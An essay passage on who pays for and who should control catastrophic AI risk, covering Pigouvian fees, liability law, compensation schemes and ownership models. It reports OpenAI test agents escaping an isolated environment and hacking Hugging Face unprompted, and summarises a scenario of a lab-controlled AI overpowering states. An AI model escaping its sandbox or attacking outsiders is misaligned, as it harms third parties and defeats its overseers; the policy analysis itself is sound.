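A government can also charge for a risk before any accident happens. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the harm an activity does to outsiders. For a bet that could end humanity, the tax would be roughly the probability that it does, multiplied by the value of everything lost. The tax works even if no warning ever comes, because the developer pays before training the system.

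Trout's 2024 paper proposes a version in which developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, and the government takes over their liability for disasters that private insurers won't cover. He admits that for extinction the fee is really a tax, since the government could not pay out either.

The authorities would have to measure several things:

- how much computing power the run uses, adjusted for improvements in software
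- how likely a system of that size is to cause each kind of disaster within a given time
- how much harm each disaster would do
- how much the developer's own precautions reduce the danger

Only the first is fairly easy. Nuclear operators once paid the government a fee based on a plant's maximum power output, and Trout points out that this gave them no reason to be careful once they had built the plant. A fee based only on computing power would have the same fault, because it would encourage developers to train smaller models but not to train them more safely.

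Trout would estimate the probabilities by surveying experts, including the developers, every year. He would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks each person for their own answer and a prediction of everyone else's. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. In theory, each person does best by answering honestly if most others do. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee and surveying far more independent experts than developers.

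The method rewards honest opinions, whether or not they are correct. Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys disagreed widely about the danger, and paying them would not have supplied the missing evidence. Small disagreements about p would also change the fee greatly. If humanity is valued at $12,000 trillion, the fee is $12 billion if p is 1 in a million and $1.2 trillion if p is 1 in 10,000. The second fee is more than the developer is worth, so it would work as a ban.

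A correct fee could still stop a bet worth taking. If the developer in the main example kept 2% of the gain but paid for the entire loss, it would refuse any bet with p above about 0.17%, although society would gain on average from bets with p up to 7.7%. Weil's remedy for this kind of excess caution is to subsidise the work that benefits others, rather than excuse developers from paying for the risk.

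Trout would spend the fees on safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they considered useful, and the government would add more when many of them supported the same one. The standard formula sets a project's total funding by adding up the square roots of the contributions and squaring the sum. A project with $100 million from one developer would receive no extra money, while one with $25 million from each of four developers would receive another $300 million. This rewards developers for agreeing on research they all need, which each would otherwise prefer a rival to pay for.

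### The law at the end of 2026

The United States has no federal statute on who pays for an AI catastrophe, so each state's ordinary tort law applies. Weil thinks a developer that has run the standard tests before release is unlikely to be liable if someone then defeats the safeguards and uses the model for a huge fraud, even if the developer's engineers knew the safeguards might fail. A law that California's governor signed in 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

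Some proposals would protect developers instead. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would give them immunity from some lawsuits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make with AI tools, if the developers publish certain technical information. Ball would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model if they joined a private certification scheme that the government oversees. This kind of protection gives up some deterrence in return for outside supervision, so it makes sense only if the supervisors are stricter than the courts would have been.

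Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley took the opposite approach in their AI LEAD Act, also from 2025, which would let people sue over AI systems under federal product liability law. Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims prove fault, partly by letting courts presume that a developer's fault had caused the harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because governments and the European Parliament were not going to agree on it. A revised Product Liability Directive remains in place and covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, so victims can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data without proving negligence. It does not make companies pay for risking a catastrophe if the catastrophe doesn't happen.

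### Who paid for the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents is close to the warning case Weil had in mind. OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment meant to be isolated. The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Nobody had told them to attack it. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says this was one of 80 known incidents.

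Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion but decided not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack a crime and asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build better cyber defences. He told CNN that his company of about 200 people had neither the means nor the wish for a long legal fight with the biggest AI developers, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian report on the interview. When asked whether OpenAI had accepted, he said only that the talks were good. Press reports on the lawsuits that followed mention no payment.

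On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in California. The group says it had to divert staff and resources to respond to the attack. It accuses OpenAI of switching off the agents' cyber safeguards and giving them tasks they couldn't solve as intended. It wants a court order against further break-ins. OpenAI calls the case meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

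California sued OpenAI on November 16, arguing that its practices endanger the public. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes to those practices and take away any profits they produced. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

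The state also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000. It could be far higher if the judge counted every customer whom the state alleges OpenAI misled about safety. Losing profits or having to redesign its tests could cost OpenAI much more than either total.

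Under Weil's plan, Hugging Face would have had a stronger reason to sue. Suppose the attack cost it $10 million, and a court found that running the tests without adequate safeguards carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $100 trillion disaster. Punitive damages would be $1 billion. Few companies would give up a claim that large. But OpenAI could settle for a few hundred million dollars, and then no court would decide how dangerous the tests had been.

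Existing law could handle a harm of this size, because the victim survived and OpenAI can pay and has published how the attack happened. Governments are also using it to sue over other harms. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) mentions a lawsuit by British Columbia over a school shooting, and at least eight American states had already sued over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Liability could become a strong deterrent against accidents that cost billions of dollars, especially if legislatures adopted strict liability and compulsory insurance.

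As the possible loss grows beyond what a developer owns, the law has to rely more on estimates of disasters that haven't happened, and for extinction it can rely only on those estimates. Even if a developer pays for that risk in advance, the money may not reach the people exposed to it. In Weil's clinical trial example, 100 patients share $2 billion for a risk that the company also imposed on everyone else.

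## Giving everyone a share of the gains

Bostrom and colleagues think that everyone exposed to the risk should receive something in return. They imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If somebody builds superintelligence, she shares the danger, so fairness requires that she also get a commensurate share of the benefit if things go well.

They generalise her case into a Risk Compensation Principle, which says that governments should consider arranging compensation for people put at risk by someone else's activity, whether or not the harm occurs. The principle matters most when nobody could pay for the harm afterwards, as with a bet that could end humanity.

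In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had already proposed a broader rule, the common good principle. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 28*, the principle is that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A developer working purely for profit could follow the Risk Compensation Principle by paying the girl, but would still violate the common good principle. Bostrom wanted people to commit to it early, before anyone knows who will benefit most. A member of the reading group replied that everyone would support the principle until one party gained an advantage, and that this party would then be unlikely to share.

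Because no one knows who will win, selfish people also have a reason to agree to share the gains. Most would prefer a modest, certain share to a tiny chance of a vast fortune. Economic growth could also make sharing cheap. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of its output would give every person $40,000 a year. They think the most important thing in a world that rich would be that everyone gets some share.

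They qualify their principle by warning that charging innovators for the harm they risk, without also rewarding them for the good they do, can be worse than doing neither. For example, a developer that paid for the whole loss but kept only 2% of the gain would refuse many bets that society should want.

### What full compensation would cost

At $10 million per life, compensating 340 million Americans for a 1% chance of death would cost $100,000 each, or $34 trillion in total. The table shows how the cost changes with the chance of death, p, and the value placed on a life.

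| Catastrophe probability | Each American, at $10 million per life | All Americans | Everyone on Earth, at $1.5 million per life | Everyone on Earth, at $10 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $340 billion | $1.2 trillion | $8 trillion |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $3.4 trillion | $12 trillion | $80 trillion |
| 1% | $100,000 | $34 trillion | $120 trillion | $800 trillion |
| 10% | $1 million | $340 trillion | $1,200 trillion | $8,000 trillion |

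The bottom row is too low, because extra money is worth less to people as they get richer. Suppose that θ, which measures how fast this happens, is 2, and that a year of life is worth 4.5 years' consumption, as in the earlier calculations. To make up for a p of 1%, a person would need to consume about 5% more for the rest of their life. For 10%, they would need to consume twice as much, and for 15%, almost five times as much. Above about 18%, no increase would be enough.

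The last two columns differ because people with less money pay less to avoid danger, so estimates based on their choices give a lower value for a life in a poor country. If that value is proportional to income, someone in a country where incomes are a tenth of America's would receive $10,000 for a 1% risk of death, while an American would receive $100,000.

Defenders of this difference can argue that each sum equals the same number of years' income and may improve the two lives equally. Critics can answer that the lower figure measures what the woman can afford, not how much her life matters, and that she faces the same death. A chemical company that used such figures in ordinary planning would have a financial reason to build its plant beside the poorest town. An AI developer can't save money by choosing a location, because the risk reaches every country at once. But adjusting the sums for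 income still cuts the total bill from $800 trillion to $120 trillion, which could make a bad bet look affordable.

Paying everyone the same $15,000 would also cost $120 trillion. It would give the woman more than her choices imply she needs, and the American far less. That seems fairer than paying by income, but it would not fully compensate people in rich countries.

Nobody could pay such sums in advance. The bet creates no new wealth until it succeeds, so money for one exposed person would have to come from another, and compensation has to come out of the gains. If the company in the main example gave away its $20 trillion, everyone would get $2,500, enough to make up for a p of about 0.17%. The rest of the $1,000 trillion gain would reach people in other ways, such as cheaper goods and better medicine. Whether the girl is compensated therefore depends mainly on whether those benefits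 reach her village. Any further payment depends on somebody keeping a promise after becoming very rich.

### A promise made before the money arrives

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that developers sign a contract to give away part of their profits if these ever become enormous. The amount depends on a company's yearly profit as a share of world output. In their illustrative version, a company owes:

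- nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output
- 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%
- 20% of the part between 1% and 10%
- 50% of anything above 10%

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.3 trillion, for a total of $488 billion, or about 10% of its profit. Divided equally among 8 billion people, that would be $61 each. If a life is valued at $1.5 million, forty years of these payments would compensate for a p of about 0.16%. Apple would have owed nothing in 2018, when its profits were about 0.06% of world output.

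A company might sign a promise to share windfall profits because the promise costs little while a windfall is unlikely, and it brings goodwill, easier recruitment and less risk of expropriation. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American corporate law allows this, because courts should judge the gift by its expected cost at the time of signing. But the promise becomes more expensive as the windfall gets closer, so companies need to sign early. A model by Bova, Mueller and Harack in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) is encouraging, because firms in it often gain by joining, join more often when competition is more dangerous, and rarely want to withdraw after learning one another's capabilities.

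Collecting the money may be harder than getting a company to sign. A company that owed $488 billion a year could profitably spend tens of billions looking for a way out. The contract can cover subsidiaries to stop the company hiding profits in them, but O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the rule of law might fail against one of the most powerful organisations in the world, which could bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest giving the body that distributes the money a stake in the company, and access to any AI that would help the company in court. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student warns that even honest English judges might strike out a term designed to secure adequate damages, because they could see it as a disguised penalty.

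### OpenAI's cap and its replacement

OpenAI tried a different limit when it created a company to raise money in March 2019. The company's first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in (OpenAI, 2019). Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and any excess would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors, but it reserved the right to change the arrangement.

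OpenAI negotiated the caps with each investor separately. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. OpenAI had not confirmed these reports.

In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares, whose value can grow without limit. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was thought to need such shares to keep raising billions of dollars. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation also has a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

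OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that this made the foundation one of the best-resourced philanthropies ever. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had previously held most of the rights to profit in a company worth well over $500 billion.

Which arrangement gives the nonprofit more depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. The table assumes the old caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total before the nonprofit received anything. It leaves out the warrant and any new shares that dilute the foundation's stake.

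| What OpenAI is eventually worth | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Foundation's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is only moderately successful. If OpenAI becomes enormously rich, the nonprofit gets far less than under the old one, unless the warrant makes up nearly $14 trillion. The public would also have the strongest claim to a share in that case.

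The foundation's mission covers all of humanity, but no individual can demand money from it. It initially committed to spend $25 billion, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated over the restructuring for almost a year and obtained concessions, so OpenAI could not do entirely as it liked. Still, the cap lasted less than seven years and ended before the company was rich enough for it to produce a windfall for the public.

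### Public funds and government stakes

A government can hold shares in AI companies for its citizens. OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake so that citizens would share in the gains (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). OpenAI has also proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give all citizens a stake in AI-driven growth, including those who own no shares. As of July 2026, the stake was still a matter of reported talks, and the fund was still a proposal. Both ideas have precedents. The US government already owns part of the chip maker Intel, and Alaska pays its residents a dividend from a fund built on its natural resources.

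At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, a 5% stake would be worth $25 billion, or $74 per American. OpenAI would have to be worth $680 trillion for the stake alone to compensate Americans for a 1% risk of death. The proposal makes more sense as a way to share ordinary commercial success than as payment for risking everyone's life.

Shares that a government already owns are harder for a company to take back than a promise of future donations. But Kalash warns that a government that profits from a company may be less willing to investigate it or enforce the law against it, and that companies might give up a few percent of their shares to buy political protection. He would put the shares in a separate fund with little or no voting power, and give the company no immunity from lawsuits or competition law and no automatic rescue if it failed.

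### Shares in citizens' own names

A government could also give the shares directly to citizens. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare this with a wealth fund and with a universal basic income, which pays everyone cash from taxes. They explain that if machines do nearly all the work, people can no longer pressure governments or employers by striking, and a government might stop paying a basic income to people it no longer needs. Citizens who owned shares could vote as shareholders and would receive dividends wherever the company moved.

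Trammell and Ho illustrate a still stronger form of control by imagining that each citizen has a switch that could shut down some of the machines, much as workers can withdraw their labour. They acknowledge that building such switches into vital equipment would be immensely risky.

They also think a basic income might not disappear. Every rich country supports large numbers of elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value. Citizens who wanted more security could also buy shares with their basic income, but some would save too little, and small investors often can't buy shares in private companies. If the government hands out shares instead, it may need to restrict their sale so that people who need money now don't sell before the gains arrive. Even then, shares protect their owners only while courts and governments respect property.

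| Scheme | Who is covered | When they are paid | What backs the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Potentially everyone | After profits pass 0.1% of world output | A contract, and courts able to enforce it |
| OpenAI Foundation | Anyone the foundation chooses to help | As the foundation spends its money | Its shares, and oversight by state attorneys general |
| National wealth fund or government stake | Usually one country's citizens | When the shares pay dividends or the government sells them | The government's ownership, and its voters |
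| Universal basic income | One country's citizens | Regularly, out of taxes | Voters and the government's power to tax |
| Citizens' own shares | One country's citizens | When the company pays dividends | Each citizen's property rights |

The girl in Azerbaijan would receive nothing from an American fund, American basic income or shares for American citizens. These schemes would leave out about 96% of the people exposed to the risk. They could even make her position worse, because a generous dividend would give American voters a reason to support a bet they might otherwise oppose, without reducing her risk.

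O'Keefe and colleagues prefer worldwide payments because governments usually favour their own citizens and many countries would have no way to tax a foreign developer. They leave open whether the money should go to people or governments, and whether poorer countries should get more. A rich country could also choose to share its wealth. Bostrom and colleagues note that a sufficiently wealthy country could give everyone in the world an excellent standard of living for 0.1% of its output.

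### Whether a share makes the risk permissible

The argument that a share of the gains can make the risk permissible depends on each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Suppose p is 1% and success would double the girl's consumption for life. An increase of only about 5% would make up for the danger, so the bet is very good for her. If everyone else also gains on balance, and the gains are fairly divided, nobody can complain that others are getting rich at their expense. The bet would then come close to meeting Hansson's condition that a risk belong to a fair system that works to each person's advantage. It would also satisfy contractualists who judge a risk by people's prospects.

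The opposing answer is that paying someone doesn't give you the right to endanger them. Suppose a man secretly stores explosives under his neighbour's house, with a 1% chance that they kill her. A year later he removes them and leaves her a cheque for $100,000. By the usual valuation of such a risk, he has paid in full, and she may be glad of the money, but he had no right to endanger her without asking. A developer that sets the payment itself, without the consent of the people it endangers, treats them the same way.

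The payment also goes to the wrong people in one respect. Compensation for an ordinary accident goes only to the people who were injured, whereas a bet on human survival pays everyone when no one has been harmed and can't pay the victims if it kills everybody.

The second answer is more convincing when a company decides alone. An adequate share removes one serious objection, that the company's owners profit from a risk that others bear for nothing, but it doesn't give the company the authority to decide for those others. A share would matter more if the decision belonged to a body entitled to act for the people at risk, because that body would have good reason to refuse any bet that left them uncompensated. Bostrom and colleagues claim only that sharing the benefits makes a policy fairer, not that it is enough to justify the risk.

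Sharing could also make a developer less careful through moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this danger and still think the clause is worth having. They acknowledge that it distributes profits but leaves control of the AI in private hands. The girl could receive her $61 a year and still have no say in whether the company builds its next model.

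## Who should own the developers: companies, states or the world

Ownership gives people a say in what a company builds next, which a payment alone does not. People could own the frontier developers through their national government, through an organisation of many governments, or by holding shares themselves. Each would put a different group in charge of the bet.

### The case for a state owner

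In May 2026, Taimur Baig, chief economist of the bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, argued for nationalising parts of the AI industry. The Business Times' *Who should own AI?* sets out their case before answering it. They think AI is dangerous in a similar way to nuclear technology, which states control because it can destroy cities as well as supply power. They also fear that a few firms will turn their wealth into political power. They think the public deserves a share because public money paid for much of the research behind AI, and because everyone produced the data used to train the models.

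Others have also proposed or considered government ownership. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize the companies and pay their owners nothing. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues for a takeover only if the two companies fail in the financial markets. Even Sam Altman wrote in early 2026 that he had long thought it might be better if building AGI "were a government project", according to Open Forum's *Gods and demons*.

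In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he did not believe it would leave superintelligence to start-ups with poor security.

The four main arguments for state ownership are that a state answers to voters, bears losses that a company can ignore, can end the race between domestic developers, and can protect the technology from thieves and spies.

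### Whose losses a government counts

The claim about losses does well in the main example, where success is worth $1,000 trillion to humanity and the developer keeps $20 trillion of it. Suppose the US government owns the developer and takes that profit. Americans also receive 26% of the other benefits, which is their share of the world economy. The country gains about $275 trillion. Extinction would cost it 340 million lives, or $3,400 trillion at $10 million each. A government that cares only about Americans should then accept a p of up to

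275 / (275 + 3,400) = 7.5%.

That is close to the social threshold of 7.7% and far below the company's 95%. The government ignores most of the people at risk, but it also ignores most of the gain, and these omissions roughly cancel out when richer people's lives are assigned a higher monetary value. This changes if the government keeps the technology for its own citizens. If Americans received 80% of the gain, the highest risk they would accept would rise to 19%, and everyone else would face more danger for the remaining 20% of the gain.

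However, an average American would not make the decision. A president who expects a successful launch to bring him lasting power has the same personal reason to gamble as the head of a company.

The calculation also assumes that no other country would take the bet, but states race each other too. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, merging five moderately hostile teams into two can cut the chance of disaster from 45% to 23%. But if the two teams are states that each consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, the merger cuts it only to 42%.

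Nationalisation could create some of that hostility. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom argues that China and other rivals would have more reason to build their own systems if the US government owned the leading project than if they could own part of it. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought expect that merging all Western projects would reduce racing within the West, but find its effect on the race with China unclear. They tentatively oppose a merger because they think it would concentrate too much power.

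### What voters can see

In *Gods and demons*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argues that a democratic state exists to serve all its people and answers to them, which gives it a legitimacy that a company lacks. This is the best argument for public control, but voters can judge only what they know about. Bostrom points out that only a few congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Vice-President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. Secrecy that protects an AI project from foreign spies also makes it harder for voters to hold their government to account.

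A state owner would also be its own regulator. If its safety agency ordered a delay, the government would lose money and perhaps its lead over a rival. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it had this conflict until Congress split it up in 1974.

Outsiders would lose some of the ways they can now hold a developer to account. California can sue OpenAI and ask for its profits, but a state would find it much harder to sue the federal government over a secret programme. Jacob Coxon could resign from Anthropic and publish his reasons, but an employee who did the same in a classified project might go to prison.

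### Whether ownership protects the technology

The Business Times replies to Baig and Annett that guards can fence off uranium but not software, which has already spread to millions of laptops. This is true of models that anyone can download, but not of the newest frontier models, whose files sit in data centres that can be guarded. The article concedes that the nuclear comparison fits these frontier models best.

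A government can demand good security without owning anything, however. Bostrom describes how the United States controls defence companies such as Lockheed Martin, which belong to private shareholders:

- It is their main customer, so it can largely dictate terms.
- It decides which staff may see secrets and which technology foreigners may receive.
- It places its own employees in their factories to check quality and compliance.
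- Under the Defense Production Act, it can make companies disclose what they are able to produce and put government orders first.
- It can block foreign investors from buying a controlling stake.

Buying five developers worth $1 trillion each would cost $5 trillion, which is about $14,700 per American or 17% of a year's US GDP. The purchase would transfer control of the companies but would not by itself make any model safer.

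Ackerman would have the government use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies without paying. But as Bostrom describes the Act, its powers concern orders, information and prices, and none of them transfers a company to the state. Bostrom also notes that the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes property. The government would pay much less if it waited for the companies' shares to collapse, as in the Schneier on Security article. But it might wait too long, since a company that has run out of money can still have a dangerous model.

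### Whether slower work is a drawback

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes every kind of nationalisation, both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the public to own half of each large AI company. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that President Trump had said a few days earlier that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Thierer thinks markets discover what works because many firms try different ideas and most fail, whereas officials who owned the companies would have to pick the ideas in advance. He would deal with the dangers through broad taxes and general regulation.

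The Business Times similarly expects state ownership to make AI safer but slower to arrive and less capable. It applies this objection to frontier companies, and even more strongly to the thousands of start-ups that build medical or banking tools on other people's models. The objection is convincing for the start-ups, because their failures are small and competition improves their products.

For frontier models, the slowness of a state project is partly an argument for state ownership. Trial and error is a poor method when one error could kill everyone, and in Gan's model a slower pace lowers p. But slowness is a drawback if it lets a less careful country take the lead, or if the state project works as slowly on safety as on capabilities.

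### If a company outgrew the state

Leaving the developers in private hands has its own danger, which the AI researcher Cotra (2026) examines in *Could a company overpower nations?* Cotra begins by noting that today's leading companies have been within a few months of each other. That small gap could matter far more once AI does most of the work of improving AI.

Suppose, hypothetically, that capability doubles every year. A company three months ahead of its rival then has a system about 1.2 times as capable. If capability doubles every two weeks instead, the same lead makes its system about 90 times as capable.

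By then, Cotra expects, armies and police forces would need AI to protect people from other AI, and only the leading company's system might be good enough. If Anthropic were ahead, people might have to rely on its model Claude to protect them from Claude. The leading company could train systems to obey its chief executive and sell them to the government. Or it could keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

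Cotra stresses that this depends on a very rapid acceleration. If progress speeds up gradually, rivals and governments have time to respond. Keeping several companies evenly matched would be one remedy, but she points out that a closer race leaves less time for safety work. She prefers two other rules, both of which need an outside party to check compliance.

The first would make a company offer for sale any model that it uses internally. This could also strongly restrain companies. If a model was too dangerous to release, as many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their newest ones were, the company could not use it internally either. But the rule could instead push a company to release a dangerous model to keep using it.

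Her second rule would make companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and set up controls to stop anyone from secretly training them otherwise. A government project would need this rule just as much. A president who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them will refuse. Bostrom warns that AGI could automate policing, propaganda and much military work, which would make a coup easier. Nationalisation would therefore move the power Cotra fears from a company to people who already command an army.

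### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested a government's power over a private developer. Anthropic would not let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on deciding for itself how to use what it had bought.

The dispute escalated in February, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without those limits. It also threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, which would push it out of military work. These threats contradict each other, because together they imply that Claude is both essential to the military and too unreliable for it to use.

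The government carried out the second threat in March by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

Anthropic won the first case in August, when Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for speaking out. She found that officials wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" and had no real basis for believing it would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

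Anthropic lost the second case on September 25, when a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it two to one. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work that the military considered necessary. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model it had already delivered, but the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

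The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may still buy it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had overturned similar rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

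Both sides of the ownership debate can use this case. The majority's reasoning is a mild version of Cotra's worry, since an army that relies on a private model relies on whoever trains it. But the government was using its power to remove a restriction on AI, and one judge found that it had acted to punish criticism. If the government had owned Anthropic, the managers who objected would have been government employees, with no contract to insist on and no separate company that could sue. The public might never have heard of the disagreement.

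The case also shows that one company's refusal achieves little while it has rivals. Wroe notes that OpenAI soon signed its own defence contract, which it claimed contained the safeguards the Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic. He thinks the military's demand to decide how it uses a product is defensible for now, provided civilians oversee the military. But as AI spreads through civil life, he thinks governments will need to be more than customers and occasional regulators.

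### Four ways to share ownership

Bostrom compares a national project with three arrangements that foreigners could join. One is modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments run jointly, and another on Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a worldwide satellite network. The third is his own proposal, Open Global Investment, in which companies develop AGI under a host government's rules and anyone in the world may buy their shares.

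| Form | Owners | Who decides | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan-style project | One government | That government | It leaves out about 96% of humanity |
| CERN-style laboratory | Member governments | Their representatives | It is slow to set up, and secrets are hard to keep |
| Intelsat-style consortium | Member governments, according to what they invest and use | Mostly the largest investors | It needs a treaty, and outsiders can build a rival |
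| Open Global Investment | Anyone who buys shares | The company, within the host government's rules | Votes follow wealth |

A joint laboratory would include far more of the people at risk than a national project. But it would draw staff from many countries, which makes spying easier, and Bostrom doubts it could work as fast as a company. It would also not stop others from building AGI, just as Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union and its allies from setting up a competing network, Intersputnik. An international project could end the race only if the major powers also agreed to ban their own projects, and in 2025 Bostrom considered that a remote prospect.

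As a compromise, Intelsat's founders generally tied a country's votes to how much it invested in and used the satellite network, but gave each country one vote in one of the organization's two chambers. The United States dominated at first, and other members gained influence over time. An AI developer governed this way could protect small countries better than an ordinary company could, if they could afford to join.

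Bostrom doubts that treaties would protect the weaker partners. Britain helped the United States build the atomic bomb under written agreements that promised full cooperation after the war. In 1946, Congress passed a law that ended that cooperation, and the British had to recreate the technology at great expense. American courts also let a later statute override a treaty. Bostrom argues that the courts protect property better, because the constitutional right to compensation also covers foreign shareholders.

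But that protects an investor's money, not access to the technology. *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (Lee, 2026) treats the US order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models as a warning to other countries. A foreigner who owned shares in Anthropic would have kept the shares but lost access to the models.

Open Global Investment has many possible versions, with one company or several. In Bostrom's fullest example, a single American company sells shares worldwide, and no country may hold more than, say, 20%. The US government promises not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes. To make the promise credible, the company might put some data centres abroad. It might also build them to run only while enough foreign governments keep sending an approval signal.

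Bostrom thinks this could happen quickly because it is closer to the existing industry than the alternatives are. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta already sell shares on the stock market. SpaceX, which develops Musk's AI models, began doing so in 2026.

### Two vetoes

A national project needs only the government's approval to go ahead, while a private one needs both the company and the host government to agree, so either can stop it. Bostrom counts this as an advantage of his model.

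A second veto can prevent mistaken launches. Suppose a launch would be a mistake, a government has a 30% chance of wrongly approving it, a company has a 20% chance, and their errors are independent. A national project would launch 30% of the time, while a company that needed the government's permission would launch 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of the time.

The benefit is smaller with five companies. The chance that at least one of them wants to launch is 67%, as calculated earlier, so if the government makes a single judgement, the chance of a bad launch is 20%. If the government approves whatever the companies ask for, the chance is 67%, more than twice that of the national project.

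The government's veto is therefore the main safeguard when there are several developers, and it is only as good as the government's judgement. Officials who learn about a model from the company that built it are likely to repeat the company's mistakes. They also can't veto an experiment they don't know about. Bostrom suggests placing government representatives inside the company, because ordinary rule-making may be too slow for a rapidly changing technology.

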